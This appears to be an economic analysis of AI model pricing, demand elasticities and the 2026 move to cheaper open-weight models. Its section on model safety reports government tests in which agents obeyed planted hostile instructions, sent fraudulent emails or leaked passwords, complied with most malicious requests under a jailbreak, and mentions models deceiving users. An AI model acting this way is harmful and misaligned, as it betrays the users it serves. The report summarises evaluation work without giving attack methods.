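Launches on OpenRouter are consistent with weak substitution, at least over a few weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and had little effect on OpenAI's and Google's models. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed mostly to attract new use. Over a full year, though, Zhang and colleagues found that rivals' new models take most of a model's share. A cheap rival may therefore do far more damage by improving its model than by cutting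 its price.

Lisk's own-price elasticity, −0.78, is less reliable because it depends on how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume. The main version sets outside use equal to use on OpenRouter. If outside use is half as large as that, the elasticity becomes −1.10, and if it is one and a half times as large, −1.21. If it is twice as large, the model breaks down and demand appears to rise with price.

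Elasticities smaller than one in magnitude are also hard to reconcile with profit-seeking. At −0.7, a provider that raised its price by 10% would sell about 6% fewer tokens but take in 3% more money, with less computing to do. Either the estimates are too small or providers are charging less than they could. Lisk suggests that providers may be keeping prices low to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. Unmeasured differences in quality could explain the small estimates equally well.

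### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In summer 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two new models far more sharply than sellers of closed models usually do. It launched GPT-5.6 on July 9 in three sizes: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14. On July 30, OpenAI also cut list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. With both reductions, Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less.

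The table combines the launch prices that Willison quotes with the usage figures in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Prices are per million input and output tokens. The last three columns compare the discount period with the 19 days before it.

| Model | At launch | From July 27 | From July 30 | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $1.25 / $7.50 | $1 / $6 | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | −1.9 |
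| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.50 / $3 | $0.10 / $0.60 | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | −1.1 |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | none (no price change) |

For changes this large, economists calculate the elasticity from logarithms. For Terra it is ln 5.6 divided by ln 0.4, or −1.9, and for Luna it is ln 13.8 divided by ln 0.1, or −1.1. The spending column is the change in tokens multiplied by the change in price, which assumes that the mix of input and output stayed the same. Terra's customers paid 40% of the old price for 5.6 times as many tokens, so they spent 2.2 times as much.

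These calculations apply the deeper discounts to the whole period, although both models were discounted by only 50% for the first three days. Weighting each day by its actual discount raises the elasticities in magnitude, to −2.0 for Terra and −1.3 for Luna.

Terra and Luna were only 18 days old when the discount began, and new models normally gain customers in their first weeks. But Sol launched on the same day, and its volume rose by only a tenth. When Sol got its own 50% discount on August 17, its volume also jumped at once. Price evidently caused much of the increase for Terra and Luna. Still, cheaper models may take longer to catch on than the flagship, and a discount also draws attention to a model. Some customers may also have moved work to OpenRouter that they would otherwise have sent to OpenAI directly.

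Rapid growth is also easier from a very small base. Together, Terra and Luna rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from competitors. Most developers still sold more tokens than before. Anthropic did not, though OpenRouter's data don't show that the discounts were the reason.

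Competitors' share fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, which implies a cross-price elasticity of roughly 0.03 to 0.06, depending on whether the price cut counts as 90% or 60%. This is higher than Lisk's figure for open versus closed models and lower than Lisk's figure for models in the same group. The elasticity would probably be larger for a discount on a product that already had many customers.

Price does not easily explain what happened after August 14. Terra and Luna returned to list price, double the discounted price, yet their combined daily volume was 38% higher than during the discount. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the discount, only 32% used them at all in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them as much as before or more. OpenRouter left out "churned" accounts, which may make retention look better than it was.

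Volume rose even though most customers left. In a later post, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. These customers may have tested the models during the discount and put them to full use afterwards, when Luna still cost 80% less than at launch. If so, the discount-period figures understate the long-run response to the permanent price cut. But a few companies' plans could also have driven much of the earlier increase, which would make −1.9 and −1.1 unreliable guides to the next price cut.

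### When the list price doubled

Price increases are closer to the decision a safety-focused provider faces. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) used OpenRouter's billing records to follow customers who switched from mainly using GPT-5.4 in the three days before the launch to mainly using GPT-5.5 in the four days from April 25.

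With GPT-5.5, users paid between 49% and 92% more per token, depending on the length of their prompts. For prompts under 2,000 tokens, the average cost of a million tokens rose from $4.89 to $9.37. For prompts between 50,000 and 128,000 tokens, it rose from $0.74 to $1.10. The cost rose less for long prompts because GPT-5.5 gave shorter answers to them.

So some customers will quickly accept a much higher price for a better model. Summerville doesn't report how many, and we can't calculate an elasticity, because the study leaves out everyone who stayed with GPT-5.4 or went to a competitor. After only a few days, some of these customers may also still have been testing whether the new model was worth the money. And they were paying for more capability, so their choice is weak evidence that anyone would accept the same increase for safety alone.

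### Subscriptions

Subscribers often experience a price change as a change in their allowance. For example, when OpenAI cut the prices of Terra and Luna, it also made using them count less against the allowances of paid plans in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. There is little evidence on how subscribers respond to the monthly fee itself, and most of it comes from asking them.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked AI users in late 2025 what they would do if the price of their plan rose 25%. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 30 would keep the plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. Losing the last two groups, 35% of subscribers, implies an elasticity of −1.9. Also counting those who would downgrade as lost to the plan gives −3.7. The 18 paying Claude users answered similarly, and 8 would keep their plan while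 5 would leave.

People who say in a survey that they would leave don't have to follow through, and they may well exaggerate. On a $20 plan, the increase would be $5 a month. It is hard to believe that one in seven paying users, in a sample where most people used AI daily, would stop using AI entirely over $5 when free versions exist. Awan and colleagues also recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so they reached many people who know the alternatives well. More than 80% of respondents used at least two AI services.

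*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that only 11.4% of the students at Middlebury College in Vermont who used AI had any paid subscription, at a time when a typical plan cost $20 a month. This shows that most of these students didn't think the extra features were worth $20 when they could use the free version, but because it covers only one price, it doesn't show how many would subscribe at $15 or cancel at $25. A provider that put its safety improvements only in its paid plans would have reached few of these students.

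### What a safety surcharge would cost in sales

Suppose Anthropic passed on the full cost of the four-cent safeguard from the earlier example by raising its output prices in proportion, and customers placed no value on the safeguard. With elasticities between −0.7 and −1.9, the 1% price increase on Claude Opus 5.5 would reduce that model's token sales by 0.7% to 1.9%, and the 40% increase on Claude Haiku 5.5 would reduce its sales by 21% to 47%. These ranges assume that rivals don't change their prices and that demand for Claude resembles demand on OpenRouter. The second assumption probably overstates the loss among large firms.

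The right elasticity for this calculation depends on the provider's decision. A host of an open-weight model can reasonably start with the first row of the table below. A closed provider setting a launch price would do better to use Zhang and colleagues' estimate of −0.7, while allowing for demand that probably responds more strongly than that.

| Source | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
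| Demirer and colleagues | −1.11 | How do one host's sales of an open-weight model respond to its own price? |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | 0.5–0.7% more use for a 10% lower price | Do cheaper models get more use, if quality is ignored? |
| Zhang and colleagues | about −0.7 | How much less use do more expensive models get at the same measured capability? |
| Zhang and colleagues | −0.36 | How does use of a model change when its own price changes after launch? |
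| Lisk | −0.78 | How does use of a group of one developer's models respond to their average price? |
| Lisk | 0.126 and 0.008 | How much demand does a product lose to a price cut by a rival in the same group, or in the other group? |
| OpenRouter | −1.9 and −1.1 | How did use of two new closed models respond to deep discounts? |
| Summerville | 49–92% more per token | How much more did customers pay if they moved to a better model at twice the list price? |
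| Awan and colleagues | −1.9 | How many ChatGPT subscribers say they would leave after a 25% price rise? |
| *Generative AI in Higher Education* | 11.4% | What share of AI users at one college paid for a subscription when most cost $20 a month? |

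## Which work moves to cheaper models, and whether those models are less safe

In 2025, open-weight models cost 87–90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet for most of the year they handled under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Customers were evidently paying closed providers for something that benchmarks don't measure. If safety was part of it, a provider that spends heavily on safety is offering something customers will pay for. But if customers stayed mostly out of habit, the premium could shrink once they examined their bills closely, as many did in 2026.

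### The premium in 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Weighted by use, the price of input tokens averaged $1.86 per million for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but accounted for only 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the top earners among open models, earned $76,000.

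A 10% advantage in quality can justify a much higher price if the hardest tasks are the valuable ones. Nagle and Yue therefore looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open rival. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding test. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more, even though it cost $2 per million tokens and Qwen cost 18 cents.

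Nagle and Yue then simulated moving the users of every such closed model to a better and cheaper open one. Average prices fell by about 70% and average scores rose by 14%. In a market for model use estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, the switch would save $24.8 billion.

That figure is a poor measure of how much customers knowingly paid for the advantages of closed models. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market, and its customers may be unusual. Nagle and Yue point out that some of them could have saved money by switching to a newer closed model. Someone who stays on an old model when the same company sells a better one for less is probably not paying for safety, and may not have checked prices recently.

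The exact share of open models in 2025 is also uncertain. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that it stayed below 30%, but later in the paper they say it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures for the summer range from 15% to 30%. Closed models had the larger share all year by any of these counts. Demirer and colleagues attribute the late decline of open models to xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programmers, so some price-sensitive customers could get a low price without using an open model.

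### What the premium could be paying for

In most of Nagle and Yue's estimates, open models got 63–88% less use than closed models with the same price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue list about ten possible reasons but can't separate their effects. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as safety, alignment, style and how often they make up answers. Customers may have tuned their prompts and software to one model's quirks, which makes switching expensive. They may want a large company to hold responsible if something goes wrong. They may also not know that a better model is available, or may choose a famous supplier to avoid blame.

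Some buyers also pay, in a sense, for safety from dangers that don't exist. Nagle and Yue met organizations that wrongly believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a Chinese model running on the organization's own machines.

With better evidence, researchers could measure how much of the premium customers pay for safety. Privacy is the easiest part to measure, because many hosts sell the same open-weight model and OpenRouter lists each host's data-retention policy. If hosts that delete all customer data can charge 5% more than equally fast hosts that don't, without losing sales, their customers value deletion at about 5% of the price. Demirer and colleagues' estimates don't isolate the value of deletion, because they adjust for all lasting differences between hosts at once.

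To test whether buyers pay for safer model behavior, a researcher could add safety test scores to Nagle and Yue's comparison and see how much of closed models' advantage disappears. But the companies with the best safety scores also have famous names and good coding tools, and the effects of those could be mistaken for an effect of safety. A cleaner test would track sales after a surprising safety result comes out while prices and capabilities stay the same. If customers switch from a model that turns out to be easy to hijack to one that isn't, they were willing to pay for the difference. Even this test would mostly measure demand for private safety, which buyers have a selfish reason to pay for.

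### What new models took from old ones

Demirer and colleagues also studied what customers did when a new model launched. They compared its daily use with that of the five most popular existing models, from about 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. If customers see two models as interchangeable, use of the old one should drop as use of the new one grows.

By this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced its predecessor, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash mainly added new usage. Customers likewise moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet later, though many stayed with the older model.

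These customers were fairly loyal to Claude. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early version of the same research, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. But Claude remained the most used model in two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests that programmers may have liked something about Claude that the benchmark missed, or that their tools worked better with it. He doesn't offer safety as an explanation.

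But the method can miss gradual losses. OpenRouter's volume grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. A model that stayed at 5 billion a day would have fallen from 10% of the total to 2%, yet a chart of its daily use would be flat. Use of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 flattened when Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ground. Some of the apparent new demand for cheap models may therefore be work that would otherwise have gone to expensive ones.

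### Using several models at once

Firms that multi-home, meaning they already have accounts with more than one provider, can change supplier more easily because they can move work between providers in an afternoon. Demirer and colleagues measured multi-homing with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. About 25% of firms used more than one model in a given month in mid-2023, and about 50% did two years later. In June 2025, most firms using more than one model still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, but a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting.

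Even these figures overstate how many firms divided their work between competitors. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that used a large and a small GPT model counts as multi-homing. Fradkin found a more even mix in coding and chat apps on OpenRouter, but an app's total combines the choices of thousands of users, each of whom may have mainly used one model.

Routing software can choose a different model for each request. AT&T, the American telecommunications company, built a router that tests models on thousands of sample tasks and sends each request to the cheapest one that should do it well. According to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*, the router starts with an open model where it can and moves up to a premium one when the task requires it. AT&T (2026) says the router can also change models during a conversation.

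Switching to a cheaper model in mid-conversation can cost more than staying with the current one. Providers store the text that a model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it, but a new model has to process the whole conversation at full price. In a 100,000-token conversation with Claude Opus 5.5, which normally costs $4 per million input tokens, reusing the stored text costs 4 cents. Kimi K3.1 Pro is half the price per token, but processing the same conversation would cost 20 cents. Counting only input, switching saves money immediately only if the new model's price is less than about a tenth of the old one's. AT&T's router accounts for this and sometimes stays with the premium model because it is cheaper.

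PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reports that routing cut AT&T's costs by up to 56% for coding and some other tasks, while quality fell by only 2%. A person who has used Claude for a year may stick with it out of trust or habit, but AT&T's router chooses models based on speed, cost and the expected quality of the answer. Safety affects that choice only if the company's sample tasks test for it. A company that cares about accuracy will probably test for that, because wrong answers lower the quality score, but resistance to misuse would not affect the score unless somebody deliberately added it.

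### The shift of 2026

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese models, most of them open, had overtaken American ones in tokens used on OpenRouter, after trailing them at the start of the year. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), the report attributes rising bills to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, and to a move from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. By August, open models had 58% of use among OpenRouter's American customers, up from 10% a year earlier, according to Tan's New York Times article *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026). Nagle and Yue's 21% for 2025 covers customers worldwide, so the change since then is hard to state exactly, but it is clearly large.

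However, a 58% share of tokens for open models would be only about 15% of spending if open and closed models still sold at their average prices of summer 2025. OpenRouter's customers also adopt open models faster than most. A PwC executive said in August that he didn't yet see clients using open models at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on open models "marginal but meaningful". Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that the research firm Gartner estimated that open models served less than 10% of business uses, and predicted that the share would pass 50% within two years.

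AT&T is the best documented case. Its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, told the New York Times that open models handled 20% of the company's AI use in May and 40% by early September. In mid-August he told Dow Jones the figure was 25%, so either the shift sped up sharply after that or the numbers are rough. The company uses about 45 billion tokens a day and expects open models' share to reach 70% or more. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that AT&T doesn't want its employees to increase their spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic would then keep its present revenue from those employees but gain little from their growing use of AI.

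Markus told the New York Times that AT&T was saving up to 80% on AI costs, when 40% of its use had moved to cheaper models. If that 40% was typical work and became 90% cheaper, the total bill would fall by only 36%. The savings could be larger if the work that moved was unusually expensive, or if routing also saved money on closed models. Dow Jones more plausibly reported that certain applications became 80–90% cheaper.

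In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend $1 million on AI over the year. By July its spending had reached a rate of $10 million a year, and it began sending some users' requests to open-weight models. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want to see another tenfold increase. The Financial Times reported this in September, and 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026) retells it for Chinese readers. Kuruvila also said that today's frontier models were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks.

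Lindy, a San Francisco startup with a few dozen employees, makes assistants that manage people's email and calendars. It paid Anthropic more than it paid its staff. Its founder, Flo Crivello, says in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Lindy moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026, and that the model was ten times cheaper and saved the company millions of dollars.

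Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service) fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of model costs. The margin became positive again after Harvey built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). A company with a negative gross margin can hardly pay extra for safety, even if it wants to.

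Cheaper closed models kept some of this business with the original suppliers. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers speaking at the publication's conference said new low-priced models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also helped them control costs.

### What moved, what stayed and why

The table shows what some of these companies did with particular kinds of work. Comment.io is a startup building a shared editor for programmers and AI agents, and SmartBear sells software tools.

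| Company | Work | Decision | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Summaries of customer calls, network management | Moved to open models | Cost, control of data, less dependence on one supplier |
| Tinder | Some requests from users | Moved to open models | Cost |
| Lindy | All traffic from its assistants | Moved to DeepSeek-V4 | Cost |
| Harvey | Tools for lawyers | Built its own model on Kimi K3 | Cost |
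| SmartBear | Repetitive technical steps | Testing open models | Cost, speed, fear that an AI lab will build a rival product |
| Comment.io | Writing software | Stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI | Fixing a cheaper model's mistakes would take weeks |

Work moves most easily to cheaper models when a company does it in large volumes and can check the results. AT&T can compare thousands of call summaries from two models and see whether the cheaper one is worse. Work that stays with more expensive models, such as difficult programming and research, is harder to check or has more serious consequences if done wrong. An executive at the Chinese developer MiniMax, which has an incentive to promote its own models, told NPR that the most advanced models may still do better at deep reasoning.

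Prices on OpenRouter followed a similar pattern in late 2025, except for legal questions. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models, while people translating text used much weaker ones and paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens. Customers with legal questions paid just 16 cents, even though mistakes in law can be expensive. A high-stakes subject evidently doesn't guarantee a high willingness to pay, although these customers may have been doing simple work, such as sorting documents, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, not law firms.

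Cost came first in nearly all of these accounts, but private safety came up too. In *AT&T Doesn't Fear the 'Token Future'*, Markus calls accuracy his main criterion for choosing between open models. He also gives data protection as a reason to use open models at all, because AT&T can run them in its own data centers and control what goes in and out. A researcher at the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that heavily regulated businesses, such as banks and hospitals, are among those most interested in open models, for the same reason. A safety-focused provider would most like to charge these customers extra, but their concern for privacy can lead them to open models instead.

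Safety concerns can also keep buyers away from cheap models. Tan reports that some American firms avoid Chinese models over regulation and data privacy, and that AT&T studies them but uses American ones, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A manager at the security company Tanium told Kulp that Chinese models tended to perform better, but she didn't know whether she wanted to offer them to customers. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm Horizon3.ai warns startups about foreign surveillance and weaknesses in the models. He benefits from such worries because his company sells security testing.

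None of these buyers said they had stayed with an expensive provider because its models refuse dangerous requests or because it researches catastrophic risks. Reporters were asking about costs, and a company may care about such things without mentioning them. But the buyers did mention privacy, accuracy and dependence on suppliers, so external safety probably played a small part in their decisions at most.

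### How far behind the cheaper models are

A buyer who waits can get most of what closed models offer for much less money. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

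The gap is wider for some dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on important benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out. But general benchmarks don't measure hacking, and in October the research group Epoch AI still put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

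### Whether cheaper models behave less safely

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). In one set of tests, CAISI gave agents an ordinary task in a simulated environment and planted hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hostile instructions as those running on American frontier models. Some sent fraudulent emails or gave away the user's passwords.

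This is a failure of private safety, since the victim is the customer. It matters most for agents that read messages from strangers, as an email assistant like Lindy's does all day. The 12-fold difference may not apply to Lindy, which uses a later DeepSeek model than those CAISI tested and may have added its own protections. But one successful attack on a customer's inbox could offset much of the saving on tokens.

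CAISI also measured resistance to misuse, an aspect of external safety. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The differences are too large to dismiss, but they don't show that low prices make models unsafe. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and it tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In the same evaluation, one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, so a buyer could have paid less without choosing DeepSeek.

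A model's safety appears to depend a great deal on its developer's efforts. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. For requests about biological weapons, this took its experts about ten minutes with one model and over seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards that take seven hours to get around won't stop a determined expert, but they are a considerable obstacle for everyone else. They also take money and staff to build, and a company competing mainly on price may prefer to save both.

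Independent ratings of companies show a similar difference, though a higher price doesn't always mean a better rating. For the winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a panel of experts graded eight developers on their policies, research and test results. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which make cheap open-weight models, got a D, and Alibaba a D−. But xAI also got a D, although its Grok 4 had the same list price as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

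The index grades companies, not individual models, and gives them credit for publishing their policies, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. The expensive providers score higher than the cheap ones, but the panel gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival.

### Who holds the data

Whoever runs a model controls what happens to users' data, since the weights can't send it anywhere by themselves. With an open-weight model, the customer can choose who runs it. A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its data to DeepSeek, which stores it in China. If the company rents the same model from an American host, the data can stay in the United States, and NPR reports that many American users do this. The company can also run the model itself, though one estimate in Sataua's article puts the cost of a suitable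 computer at around $30,000, and large models need far more.

The cheaper model can be the safer one for privacy. A bank that runs Kimi on its own machines doesn't have to trust any provider's promise to delete its conversations, while Anthropic by default keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. But the bank also has to protect the machines, check that the downloaded files are genuine and notice for itself when the model misbehaves.

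### Safeguards that users can remove

Hosting a model privately also means no outsider is watching for misuse. A closed provider can screen requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for all its customers in a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers can't recall open-weight models after release, that the models' safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use the models unmonitored. Even a careful developer can't promise that its open-weight model will keep refusing dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights can train it further.

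Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version was weaker in those fields than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company did not consider highly dangerous in either. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results made the release look reasonable at the time, but they depended on gpt-oss being behind the frontier, and the same test on a much stronger model could have a different result.

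Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes models trained on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to restore that knowledge, and the filtering didn't noticeably reduce their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a request. They had only 6.9 billion parameters, so it isn't certain that the method works as well for the largest models.

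For most of the work that companies moved in 2026, it makes little direct difference that an open model's safeguards can be removed. AT&T's call summaries are no more dangerous to the public on an open model than on Claude, and someone who wants help with an attack can download an open model whether or not AT&T uses one. Safeguards on closed models mainly delay attackers' access to the newest abilities until an open model catches up, which Epoch AI estimates took six to seven months in cybersecurity. When ordinary customers switch to cheaper models, the revenue that safety-focused providers lose affects external safety more than how those customers use the models.

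### Cheap models from safety-focused providers

Customers can get low prices without leaving the safety-focused providers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens, less than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found that a typical agent run on Claude Opus 5 cost 100 times as much as one on DeepSeek or on GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model. Much of the apparent price gap between open and closed models is therefore due to model size.

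Small models from these companies are not necessarily less safe. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at a third of the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's own automated tests, Haiku showed misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, less often than Sonnet 4.5 or the even more expensive Opus 4.1. Anthropic also released Haiku under looser security rules, because it was too weak to give much help with the most dangerous weapons. A weaker model can be safer for the public for that reason alone, even if it makes more mistakes for its users.

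Cheap models pose a financial problem for Anthropic. If AT&T sent all of its 45 billion tokens a day to Claude and paid only the input price, it would owe $180,000 a day for Opus 5.5 or $4,500 for Haiku 5.5. If AT&T moved from Opus to Haiku, Anthropic would keep the customer and most of the safeguards would stay in place, but it would have 97.5% less revenue from AT&T to fund its safety research.

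## How subsidised prices change the competition

If the Haiku tokens cost Anthropic half of AT&T's $4,500 a day to produce, it would still have $2,250 a day left to help pay for research. But AI companies sometimes sell below cost and let investors or another line of business cover the difference. A safety-focused provider then has to compete with prices that don't cover its rivals' costs.

### Two ways to lose money

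Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens. If running the model costs $6, the provider loses $1 on every million, and each new customer adds to the loss. If running it costs $2, the provider earns $3 on every million. Selling a billion of these million-token units earns it $3 billion. If it also spends $4 billion on research and training, it loses $1 billion overall, but each new customer reduces that loss.

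A rival can hope to outlast a provider that charges less than its running costs, because that price has to rise when the outside money stops. But a provider that loses money only because of research could cut the research and keep selling at $5.

Fast growth can make research losses look worse than they are. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with a chain of stores. Each store loses money at first and makes money later, but the owner keeps opening more. In the third year, three older stores earn $7,500 in a month and four new ones lose $22,000. The chain therefore makes a record loss, even though every store may eventually pay off.

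Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the same argument about models, as Dubach explains in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A model that costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion after running costs is a good investment. But if the company spends $5 billion on the next model in the year it earns that $2 billion, it reports a $3 billion loss. The argument depends on customers continuing to pay for each improvement. Dubach adds that open-source competitors shorten how long a company can charge a premium for a new model. That period is already short, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind.

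Hosts of open-weight models can charge low prices without any subsidy of their own because they didn't pay to train the models. For example, an American host's price for Kimi has to cover computers and electricity, while Moonshot, which trained Kimi, has to recover the training cost some other way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

The most detailed figures for OpenAI cover 2025. Ed Zitron published them from audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the documents. Revenue was $13.07 billion. TechSpot puts the direct cost of providing the service at $7.5 billion, which implies a gross margin of about 43%. OpenAI spent another $19.18 billion on research and development and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal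 soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026), and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Revenue covered the cost of running the models, but even with no research spending, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion after marketing and overheads.

The research firm Sacra estimates a lower margin of 33% and puts the cost of running the models at $8.4 billion, which is more than the entire direct cost in the accounts. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* describes the 33% as an adjusted figure, down from 40% a year earlier. Sacra's estimate may differ from the accounts because a company can count the cost of answering free users as marketing. The total loss is also disputed. According to Prof G Media, a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Financial Times that the true loss was $8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the audited figure.

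The table compares the two companies in mid-2026. The adjusted results exclude pay in shares, and Anthropic's also exclude charitable donations.

| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn | +$2.2bn | +$2.5bn |
| As a share of revenue | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

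OpenAI's margin figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained, as reported in Chinese in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Counting stock-based pay would add $2.6 billion to OpenAI's third-quarter loss. Anthropic's margin figures come from its stock market filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The dollar amounts for Anthropic are its margins multiplied by its revenue.

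Before these adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the company attributed the swing mainly to $2 billion of donation matching and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter is a poor guide to its prices, because nearly all of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares and similar financing.

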